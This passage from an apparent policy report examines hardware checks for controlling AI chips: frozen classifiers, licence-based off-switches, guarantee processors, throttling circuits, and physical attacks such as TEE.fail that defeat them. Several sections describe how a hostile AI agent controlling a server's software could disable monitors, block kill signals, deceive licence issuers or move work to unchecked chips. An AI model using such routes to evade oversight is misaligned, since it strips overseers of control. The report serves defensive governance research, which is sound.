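This arrangement gives the chip only tasks from the top of the table, but harm is found only after it has happened. Finding it then helps only if the harm is reversible or money can make up for it. The model therefore excludes catastrophic harm and relies on the evaluators' ceiling to prevent it. The chip can enforce the ceiling exactly, but the evaluators still have to judge how much compute a given agent can safely have. If the agent can do serious damage with very little compute, any budget large enough to be useful is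 unsafe.

Chandra and colleagues also rate agents that moderate content for an online community as only a medium fit, because people often cannot establish whether a particular decision caused harm. These agents seem suitable in other ways, since the community's members are easy to identify and can reverse a bad decision.

### Freezing a classifier into silicon

Even if nobody can write a rule for harmful content, a manufacturer could build a learned classifier into a chip. A chip normally reads each weight from memory and multiplies it by an input. If the weight never changes, a designer can replace the memory and the multiplier with a few fixed connections. To multiply a binary number by 5, for example, a circuit can shift it two places, which multiplies it by 4, and then add the original number.

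In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a chip with a whole language model built into it, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. Researchers in China have proposed similar "hardwired-neuron" processors, which would represent a model's weights in the pattern of metal wires above the transistors. Both designs are meant to make models faster and cheaper to run, but the same technique could build a safety classifier into a chip.

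A frozen classifier would meet some of the conditions for fixed hardware well. Its weights and the rules for combining them are a complete specification, so a tester can run the same classifier in software and compare its outputs with the chip's bit for bit. But this only shows that the chip computes the classifier correctly. It can't show whether the classifier identifies harm correctly, because nobody has a similar specification of harm to test it against. SHA-1 circuits have the same problem, since they compute the function perfectly but the function itself is insecure.

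Other parts of a model may also remain adjustable after its weights are frozen. Taalas's chip lets customers adapt the model by adding small sets of extra weights. If a safety classifier allowed this, anyone who could load extra weights could change its decisions without altering the fixed ones.

A chip can also protect a classifier by checking that weights kept in ordinary memory are authentic. A signature check when the model loads would miss any changes an attacker makes to the weights in memory afterwards. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that checks weights every time they enter the chip.

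For a model with 4-bit weights, the method works as follows:

1. Before use, trusted software divides the weights into blocks of 512 and changes the lowest bit of some of them, so that each block satisfies a secret equation with a 36-bit answer.
2. The answer for each block depends on the blocks before it. If someone alters a weight, the checks on later blocks become unpredictable too.
3. The chip starts to compute with a block once it and at least one following block have passed.
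4. It keeps the results inside the chip until it has verified a 128-bit tag for the whole segment of weights. A forged tag has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing.

The circuit protects the model's intermediate results in a similar way. In tests on a small language model, the checks added 0.41% to the time for reading the weights. Changing the lowest bits also made the models less than 0.4% worse at predicting text, on average. The circuit's design matched a software reference exactly, and the same kind of test works for AES.

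Whoever holds the key can update authenticated weights, unlike hardwired weights, so a company could correct a classifier or install a worse one without replacing the chip. Qi and colleagues exclude "malicious authorized models" from the threats that SILK addresses, because a harmful model with the right authentication passes every check.

Neither method corrects a classifier's mistakes. A classifier will misclassify some inputs that differ from its training data, and people can search for harmful inputs that it classifies as harmless. If one chip misclassifies an input, every other chip with the same weights will too. Either method would stop an AI agent that controlled the machine's software from replacing the classifier, but the weakest of the four adversaries, which can only send inputs, could still get harmful ones past it.

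## How would a fixed check on an AI accelerator work?

A signature check or a counter has an exact rule, but a chip also needs a way to act on the result. Researchers have worked out three main designs. In an embedded off-switch, thousands of small circuits stop the chip unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. A guarantee processor is a small computer, sealed in with the accelerator, that can enforce many different rules. Resource throttling slows the chip down when a separate system raises an alarm. The designs differ in how much the manufacturer fixes at the factory:

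| Design | Fixed in the circuit | Programmable | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Signature check, public key, random-number generator, usage counter | The controller that carries messages to and from the circuits | Signed licences, each with an allowance |
| Guarantee processor | The processor, its place on the data path, the tamper sensors | The rules, the way of checking them and the list of who may change them | Signed updates and, in some versions, licences |
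| Resource throttling | Four limits on memory use, each with several levels | Nothing that software on the machine can reach | The decision to throttle, and by how much |

### A switch that needs regular permission

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a chip that stops unless it has recently received permission to run, much as a lawnmower cuts out when the user lets go of the handle. If the chip instead ran until it received a command to stop, its owner could easily defeat the off-switch by disconnecting the chip from every network.

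Each of the thousands of security blocks on the chip goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
3. The owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with ECDSA, using a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
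5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic.

A block that performs one operation per clock cycle at 1.41 GHz needs an allowance of about 61 trillion operations to run for half a day. A 46-bit counter can hold that number.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day for five years, the authoriser issues about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any of the old ones is about one in 10²⁵.

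A block can control any small piece of logic that the chip needs. One block might control an adder, and another might control a router that sends a packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Without this logic, the whole computation goes wrong, so the design avoids the mistake in Apple's camera light as long as the blocks cover every route through the chip. If some adders had no block, a programmer could write software that used only those adders, so auditors would have to inspect the chip's layout.

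The signature check takes up most of each block. A compact ECDSA circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the paper allows 40,000 for the whole block. On an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget, because designers of payment cards have found that protecting such circuits against side channels and induced errors takes extra space. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would fill 5% of the chip. A designer could reduce this to 0.5% by using only 1,000 blocks.

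Only the blocks have to be trustworthy. An ordinary programmable controller can collect the random numbers and deliver the licences, since it cannot forge a signature. An AI agent that took over this controller could stop the chip by discarding licences, but could not keep it running without them. The messages are small, but they still matter for a data centre that allows no data out. At 16 bytes per number, 10,000 blocks send 160 kilobytes at each renewal. The paper's estimate of about 10 kilobytes would fit a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks.

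The paper also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case someone breaks ECDSA. Some could check licences with AES-256 and a secret key, and others could use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each random number would select 50 of them, which the licence would have to list. Someone who had recorded the first 100 licences would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one attempt per second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

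None of these blocks checks what the chip is computing. A chip with a valid licence could be training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, and the authoriser has to find out which by other means.

### Licences in firmware and a switch that waits for a signal

The off-switch builds on offline licensing, which researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides the scheme into a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that measures the work, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory, energy or time. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, so the basic method works commercially.

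According to Ansari, RAND's scheme would cut the performance of a chip without a valid licence to 1% of normal. This is less severe than stopping the chip altogether, but someone with 100 unlicensed chips would have roughly the computing power of one licensed chip.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that runs in firmware and counts clock cycles. The goal is to deploy it within a year, ideally by updating chips that customers already own. Every AI chip can count clock cycles, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. Each licence specifies one chip, a number of cycles and a licence ID.

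The chip must store the IDs it has used in memory that survives a loss of power and that nobody can reset. The embedded off-switch avoids the need for this memory by using a new random number in each licence request. In the firmware version, the manufacturer's signature protects the regulator's public key, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace the key. In the off-switch, the key is part of the wiring, so replacing it requires making a new chip.

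In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a switch with the opposite default. The chip runs until a trusted monitor outside it sends a 64-byte signal to slow down or stop. A circuit scans the data that the chip writes to memory for this signal, then checks the signal with a secret key and a counter that prevents reuse. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or one microsecond at 1.41 GHz. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, similar to a single block of the embedded off-switch.

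Delivering the signal is harder than checking it. The signal has to pass through a machine that a hostile AI agent may control, and if the agent blocks it, the chip keeps running. A chip with an embedded off-switch, by contrast, eventually stops if its licences are blocked. Forzani tried to hide the signal in ordinary sentences whose meaning encodes its bytes, but statistical tests could distinguish them from normal text. The secret key is another weakness, because anyone who extracts it can send valid signals. An off-switch avoids this problem because its public key can check licences but not create them.

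### A small computer beside the chip

A licence only shows that somebody has approved the chip's use. James Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switch, has also worked with Aarne and others on FlexHEG, a proposal for enforcing more detailed rules, such as a limit on the computation that goes into one model (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). FlexHEG puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", which can read the data and instructions that go in and out. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys and can also disable the chip.

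Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a version with an interlock, a component on the only path into the accelerator. A check would then work roughly as follows:

1. Data and instructions for the accelerator arrive at the interlock.
2. The guarantee processor records whatever the current rule depends on, such as the number of operations or the chips involved.
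3. It compares the record with the rule in its firmware and blocks the data if the workload breaks the rule.
4. The interlock encrypts results for other chips, so that only approved chips can read them.
5. At the end, the guarantee processor can sign a statement that the run obeyed the rule, without revealing the model.

This design avoids the double counting that makes it hard to total a training run's operations across many chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data and sends the whole list with its results. When A receives the list "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", it keeps the higher figure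 for each chip and gets the correct total of 3,000. At about 28 bytes per entry, a list for a million chips takes less than 30 megabytes.

A developer could still try to split one large run into several small ones by presenting the output of each as new data for the next. To slow this down, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only with proof that the data had existed for three months. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, totaling 27 months.

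Much of the fixed circuitry in FlexHEG would again compute AES. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. They recommend a dedicated encryption circuit, which could also limit side channels.

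The rules themselves stay programmable because nobody knows which ones governments will want. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), put "a flexible set of rules" in signed firmware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect both AI and its risks to change, and do not want countries to have to negotiate a new treaty for each problem. They suggest that a chip should stop working if it misses a firmware update for, say, three months. In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, who first developed the concept, proposes much faster updates, with new rules able to take effect every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Under this proposal, the authorities could control only which computations may run, and could not read the owner's data.

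This flexibility enlarges the trusted computing base. For an embedded off-switch, the base consists mainly of one small circuit, repeated thousands of times, and the authoriser's private key. FlexHEG adds a general-purpose processor, its firmware, a reliable clock, the encryption circuit, the tamper sensors and the keys of everyone who can approve an update. The base also includes the accelerator's operation counters if the guarantee processor relies on them. AMD's microcode flaw was in the check that decides which updates a processor accepts, and FlexHEG depends on the same kind of check for every rule it enforces.

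Petrie and Aarne want to publish the design so that outsiders can examine it. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations, so that the check doesn't depend on trusting the accelerator. Repeating the work of one of the 192 cores on a recent Nvidia chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power, which is still a lot for a processor that engineers want to keep simple.

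A guarantee processor can run learned checks as well as exact ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could search a workload's records for signs of disguised training. But some questions can't be answered from the data. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for flaws in a computer system. The computation can be the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

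### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

Stopping a chip is a drastic response to an alarm that may be false, especially if other people's work is running on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that slow language models but have little effect on most other programs.

The circuits limit access to two kinds of fast memory on the chip. All the processor cores use the level-two cache, and each core also has its own shared memory for the programs running on it. A language model uses these memories differently in each of its two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one word or word fragment at a time.

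Ma and Forzani tested ten possible limits on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and selected four. The table shows how much performance the main calculations lost when the simulator cut each resource to an eighth, or made the cache eight times slower to respond:

| Limit | What the circuit does | Loss when reading the prompt | Loss when writing the answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
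| Cache size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Lets a core use fewer sections of memory at once | 63% | 17% | None |

An 80% loss means the same work takes five times as long. No single limit slows both phases that much, so a designer would need at least two. But most pairs slow the model less than one would expect from their separate effects.

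The circuits need few transistors and act quickly. A flip-flop stores one bit and takes a few dozen transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only a few millionths of the transistors on a chip the size of an H100. A limit changes in one clock cycle, and the slowest of the three limits that Ma and Forzani timed takes about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, that is 57 microseconds (they report about 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units).

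To measure how the limits affect other work, Ma and Forzani ran six programs from scientific computing, graphics and file conversion. The three cache limits slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The limit on shared memory also had little effect on most of them, but it noticeably slowed one physics simulation that relies on that memory. Switching off processor cores, the obvious alternative, slowed nearly everything.

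These results show that the circuits can distinguish language models from other kinds of program, but not dangerous language models from harmless ones. If two customers run chatbots on the same chip, a cache limit slows both, even if only one is dangerous.

Ma and Forzani leave the decision to throttle to another system. One option they mention is a classifier on the chip that detects misbehaviour, which would require a much better understanding of how models work internally. The other is a signed signal from a trusted authority, which has the same delivery problem as Forzani's kill switch. The low cost and fast response therefore apply only to throttling, which is easier than deciding when to throttle.

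Slowing a model also helps only if somebody uses the extra time. An attack that takes an AI agent ten minutes at full speed would take 50 minutes on a chip running at a fifth of full speed. If the agent can spread its work over five such chips, much of that delay disappears. Ma and Forzani expect some agents to switch to a smaller model to keep up their speed, and count this as a success because the smaller model is less capable.

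### Placing the limit below software

The case for such circuits depends on the second of the four adversaries, an AI agent that controls the software around the check. Ma and Forzani point out that ordinary permission systems assume an accountable person behind every program. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and its goals may differ from those of the person who started it. If a safeguard runs in software the agent controls, the agent may be able to change the safeguard's settings or switch it off.

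The agent cannot edit a circuit that has no software controls, however clever it is. It cannot change a key in the wiring of an off-switch or add to the switch's counter, just as a spy program cannot observe table lookups once AESENC has replaced them. An agent could defeat a software safeguard by changing its least-protected setting.

But the agent can still attack whatever the circuit depends on. It could disable the monitor that sends the alarm, deceive the people who issue licences, or move its work to chips without the circuit. Software can also interfere with a circuit indirectly. The Plundervolt attack used a voltage control to make Intel's AES circuit produce errors, so a designer also has to prevent the agent from changing power and clock settings. Ma and Forzani assume, but did not test, that neither an AI model nor a person can alter or bypass their circuits.

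A software limit can also fail without being attacked. Suppose a company tests how well its AI models can break into computers. It tells the models that they are in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected the test machines to the internet. A model could then break into a real organisation's systems, or upload a malicious package to a public software repository, without trying to escape or hide anything.

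Physically disconnecting the test network would prevent such break-ins. If no cable or radio link joins it to the outside, no software setting can put the models online. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, this is a simple rule that an inspector can check, and it works whether or not the model believes it is in a simulation.

Disconnecting the test network from the internet would not make the models more careful. They could still attack other machines on that network, and a person could still carry a harmful file out. The company would also have to run the models inside the isolated network, because the test machines could not reach them over the internet. Many useful agents need an internet connection, so a company cannot isolate them this way after release.

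As a compromise for high-risk systems, Dalrymple suggests a one-way link that lets data in but not out. Such a link could deliver new rules or licences to an isolated data centre and would block uploads to a public repository. But a model behind it could not request a web page, because the request is outgoing data, so somebody outside would have to choose what to send in.

None of the three chip designs could replace the disconnection. The chips would be doing work that their operator had approved, so their licences would be valid and an off-switch would not stop them. Throttling would slow the models only after a monitor had detected the problem. A guarantee processor on the accelerator could read the commands that the models wrote, but another processor normally executes them. To block the harmful ones, the guarantee processor would have to determine whether each target was real, even though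 none was according to the test's instructions.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's survey, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Eight have a version that can be deployed now, including cloud billing records, export controls and on-site inspections. None of the eight needs a new circuit in the chip. Embedded off-switches and FlexHEG are both rated as requiring research and development, the level for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

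Ma and Forzani published their throttling design three months later, so the survey does not rate it. The design exists only in simulation. Forzani's kill switch is a little further along, because the thesis includes working circuit descriptions for two GPU designs, though not a manufactured chip. Neither design would move the field beyond research and development on Ansari's scale.

Even with a finished design, replacing the chips used for frontier AI would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building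 this decade.

Firmware could provide a weaker check much sooner. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory traffic and power use, and Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point. They are also the easiest to defeat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari would use them where a national regulator deals with cooperative cloud companies, and reserve sealed guarantee processors for international agreements, where the parties trust each other less.

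Another shortcut is to use the network card, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre. It sits on a main data path, often includes programmable processors and encryption circuits, and may be replaceable without the accelerator manufacturer's help. Amazon makes its own cards and uses them to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Petrie and Aarne think a modified card could act as the interlock, although large cloud companies would find it costly to replace the network hardware they have customised. The card could monitor traffic between servers but not everything that happens inside each server, so it would need access to the accelerator's memory to check the rest.

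## Would the check hold against someone who has the chip?

The owner of a processor wants its AES circuit to work because it protects the owner's data, but the owner of an AI accelerator may want a check built into it to fail. For example, a company that defeats a licence check can use a chip it was not supposed to run.

The comparison with AES is weaker when the attacker owns the chip, even for a rule as exact as a signature check. The owner cannot forge the signature, but the circuit also needs power, a clock signal and intact wiring, and the owner controls all three. An owner can work in private for months and ruin a dozen chips while learning how to defeat the check. Intel did not design the AES instructions to withstand such attacks. The instructions' leaks through power use and shared buffers mattered mainly because they let one user spy on another.

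Trusted execution environments are a closer comparison. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says they separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A governance check also has to be outside the control of whoever runs the chip.

### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on trusted execution environments. They placed a device between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand parts. That is far less than the price of one data-centre GPU. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which an owner already has.

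| Target | What the researchers obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | An attestation key from a server with Intel's fully trusted status | Signing false reports that appear to come from a protected machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A signing key from OpenSSL inside a protected virtual machine | Forging that key holder's signatures |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Acceptance of a GPU attestation from a different computer | Running GPU work without protection while passing the attestation check |

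*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer checks two signed reports together, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel report, they could pair it with a genuine GPU report from elsewhere, so they did not have to break into the GPU to get the Nvidia result.

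The AES calculations were correct in every case. The weakness was in the mode of encryption, which works roughly like this:

encrypted data = E(data, key, memory address)

The same data encrypts to different results at different addresses, but to the same result each time a program writes it to the same address. From these repeats, the researchers learned which table entries the signing code had read, and they used those entries to work out the key. Attackers had used the cache to learn much the same thing about AES software twenty years earlier.

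OpenSSL's signing code ran in constant time, and AMD's processor had a feature switched on that hides encrypted memory from other software. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying these features were not enough. Both protect against observation by software on the machine, but this observer was on the memory connection.

Intel once used a safer method. The version of SGX on its PC processors changed the encryption with every write, so repeated data did not look the same in memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, giving up this protection let Intel increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The encryption circuit is fixed, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change it on current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

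### Whose job is physical security?

Neither manufacturer treated the attack as a failure of its product. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change an earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat trusted execution environments are supposed to guard against.

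The disagreement is about whether the data centre's operator can be relied on for physical security. Intel and AMD expect the operator to keep attackers away from the servers, but some customers, such as blockchain networks that let anyone contribute a machine, use the technology because they do not trust the operator.

Since the attack, some of these networks have begun to check where a processor is, accepting only machines in known cloud facilities or particular processors on an approved list. Intel has also published a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a given processor, although the tools had not shipped when an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual described it in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Such a statement helps a customer who trusts Google and worries that a stranger has the processor, but it does not help a regulator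 trying to constrain Google, because Google would be signing the statement and would have a reason to cheat.

The attack also affects some governance checks more than others. An attestation relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports until the verifier notices and revokes it. The reports could understate a training run or describe a safety test that never took place. A licence check like the one in the embedded off-switch uses a public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal. The owner has to change how the circuit behaves to defeat the check, probably one chip at a time.

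### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips that restricted what their owners could compute. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for computer games. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 card to run at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining, and later extended the limit to other cards.

The driver, a program on the owner's computer, recognised the mining workload and slowed it down. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip would stop anyone from removing the limit. So the hardware helped protect the limit, but the limit itself was in software that Nvidia could update.

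The mining limit first failed a few weeks after the RTX 3060 launched, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without it and miners kept copies. Nvidia then introduced a revised limiter, but by the second half of 2021 mining programs could recover about 70% of full speed on the newer cards. In May 2022 a mining company released software that restored full speed on most of them. The limit became pointless that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining, and Nvidia removed it the following month.

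The limiter reduced the cards' value to miners for more than a year. That may have been enough for a company trying to get the cards to gamers during a shortage, but it would be a poor result for a treaty. The case is weak evidence about exact rules in fixed circuits, because the limiter had to recognise a type of workload and relied on a driver. But it does show how quickly owners with a financial motive can share a workaround. One team wrote the software, and other owners could download it and use it without opening a chip.

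### Three levels of attacker

Asking whether a chip is tamper-proof invites a yes or no, but Ansari argues that the answer depends on who is attacking it. He divides attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence software | Make cheating cost more than complying |
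| Well-resourced group outside government | Measuring power use or emissions, disturbing the voltage | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| State with a specialised chip laboratory | Rewiring circuits, probing them directly, corrupting the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

The mining limiter fits the first row well, because all the attacks on it were in software. TEE.fail is harder to place, because it was a physical attack but used equipment a hobbyist could afford. A company might therefore not need the second row's resources to carry it out.

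Ansari expects even states to struggle to attack chips in large numbers, because rewiring or probing thousands of them one by one is implausibly expensive. He is more worried that a state could insert a weakness during design or manufacture that would then be in every chip from that production run. Stolen attestation keys are another exception, because a laboratory that extracts one key can produce any number of false reports with it. A verifier may become suspicious, though, if a single chip seems to be doing the work of thousands.

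### Evidence of tampering

Ansari proposes the standard that tampering should leave evidence, even if the chip cannot prevent it. The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A seal on a uranium container does not stop anyone from opening it, but an inspector can see if someone has.

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If an owner has tampered with a fraction f of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

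P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the owner has altered 1,000 of them to train a forbidden model. Inspecting 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of catching the owner, if tampering always leaves visible evidence. If the owner altered only one chip, to extract its attestation key, the same inspection would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works much better against mass tampering than against the theft of a key.

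The seal also has to cover the right part. The TEE.fail device sat between the memory and the motherboard, so a seal on the processor alone would have shown no sign of tampering once the attacker removed the device. An accelerator's main memory is usually in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for such a device. But the Nvidia result came through the server's ordinary processor, so if an accelerator's attestation depends on that processor, inspectors have to protect both the processor and the accelerator.

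CNAS considers making tampering evident a promising and fairly feasible next step, which could be secure enough wherever occasional inspections are possible. Full tamper-proofing would come later and make inspections less necessary. Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The strictest form he discusses includes visits at short notice and destroying sample chips to test them. The researchers who described that form think it is not yet feasible.

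Two of the chip designs also try to make tampering harder. The embedded off-switch does this by repeating the same security block many times on each chip. If an attacker with a laboratory needed an hour to disable one block, disabling 10,000 would take more than a year of continuous work on a single chip. Even a method that worked on 99% of the blocks would leave about 100 that still stopped their part of the chip when the licence ran out. This protection fails if all the blocks share a flaw, such as a mistake in the signature check or a voltage at which every counter stops counting down. Ansari also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them.

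FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is such a boundary. Engineers can concentrate their defences there, but an attacker who gets through only has to defeat one guarantee processor. FlexHEG's designers accept that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that strong physical protection could take several years to achieve.

### What a strict security standard asks of chips

A standard for AI companies gives a more detailed idea of what current chips lack. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024 for protecting AI models against theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. They are meant to protect against states' top-priority operations, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

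Nvidia's chips already meet some of the draft's requirements for accelerators. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe an identity key fused into each GPU and a startup process that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100, the links between GPUs are encrypted too, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises similar protection for whole racks of its newer Rubin chips. Thiergart and colleagues identify most of the gaps in this table:

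| SL5 draft requirement | Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| Identity key fixed at manufacture | Yes |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls | No, it depends on a protected area of the server's main processor |
| Signature check on all code the accelerator runs | Partly, because it also depends on the main processor |
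| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | No |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | No, physical attacks are outside the commercial threat model |

The Nvidia result in TEE.fail stems from the dependence on the main processor. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, avoids this weakness by leaving that processor out of the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware verifies the sequence of tasks.

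Checking the sequence matters because approved operations can do harm in combination. For example, one operation might copy data into the area of memory that holds a model's answers, and another might send its contents to a user. Each has a legitimate purpose and would pass a signature check on its own, but together they could leak the model's weights.

Outsiders also cannot examine Nvidia's protections the way they can examine AES. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test it.

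Even with better chips, Thiergart and colleagues would not rely on the hardware alone. They would keep the accelerators in shielded rooms with no connection to outside networks, and nobody could be in those rooms alone. Buyers would test a sample of chips before accepting them and inspect critical hardware periodically, for instance with X-rays.

The standard also assumes that the owner wants the protection to work. An AI company that meets SL5 is guarding its own models, so it has good reason to hire the guards and report a broken seal. If the same chips had to enforce a limit on the company, a regulator could not leave those jobs to the company's staff.

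### How each attacker would fare

An exact check in a fixed circuit should hold up best against a remote attacker, who cannot attach a device or replace a wire. A remote attacker would have to find a flaw in the circuit's design or in something around it, such as firmware that can change the chip's voltage. The attack in TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, so it does not apply here.

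An AI agent that controls the server's software already has the operating system control that TEE.fail requires and lacks only the physical device. A fixed check could therefore hold against the agent alone, but perhaps not against an agent with a human accomplice. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, so the accomplice would not need to be at the machine for long. SL5's rule that two authorised people must always be present would make such an attack much harder. The SL5 draft counts misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to them for later versions.

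No current accelerator would reliably stop a commercial owner determined to cheat, so the check has to work partly by deterrence. A large cloud company would need several employees to install the TEE.fail equipment and keep quiet about it, and it would risk fines and the loss of its customers' trust. A small firm with a few servers in a private building has fewer potential whistleblowers and may never be inspected. The equipment's low price matters more for firms like this.

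The check can at best make cheating by a state slow and visible. CNAS distinguishes between covert and open adversaries, and evidence of tampering deters only covert ones, because a government that has abandoned an agreement can turn inspectors away and work on the chips it holds for as long as it likes. An off-switch with thousands of blocks might still force the government to alter them one at a time, unless it found a flaw that all the blocks shared or had planted one before the chips left the factory.

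## What happens when a check in silicon is wrong or out of date?

Nobody can rewrite a fixed circuit, not even its designers. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide to replacing cryptographic algorithms, says that a function built into a chip is well protected from attackers, but the owner has to replace the chip if the design contains an error or the algorithm has to change. AMD could correct its RDSEED flaw in microcode, so customers didn't need new chips. Customers of Apple and of Yubico, which makes security keys, have had flaws that couldn't be fixed this way.

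### Apple's boot memory

When an iPhone starts, it first runs code from the boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents Apple sets when it makes the chip. That code checks that Apple has signed the next piece of software, much as a licence check on an AI chip would look for a regulator's signature.

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a program that gets round this check on iPhones from the 4S to the X. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists Apple's A5 to A11 chips as vulnerable. The flaw is in the code that handles data from the USB cable, not in Apple's signature rule. It is a "use-after-free", meaning the code keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, so an attacker can fill that memory with their own data.

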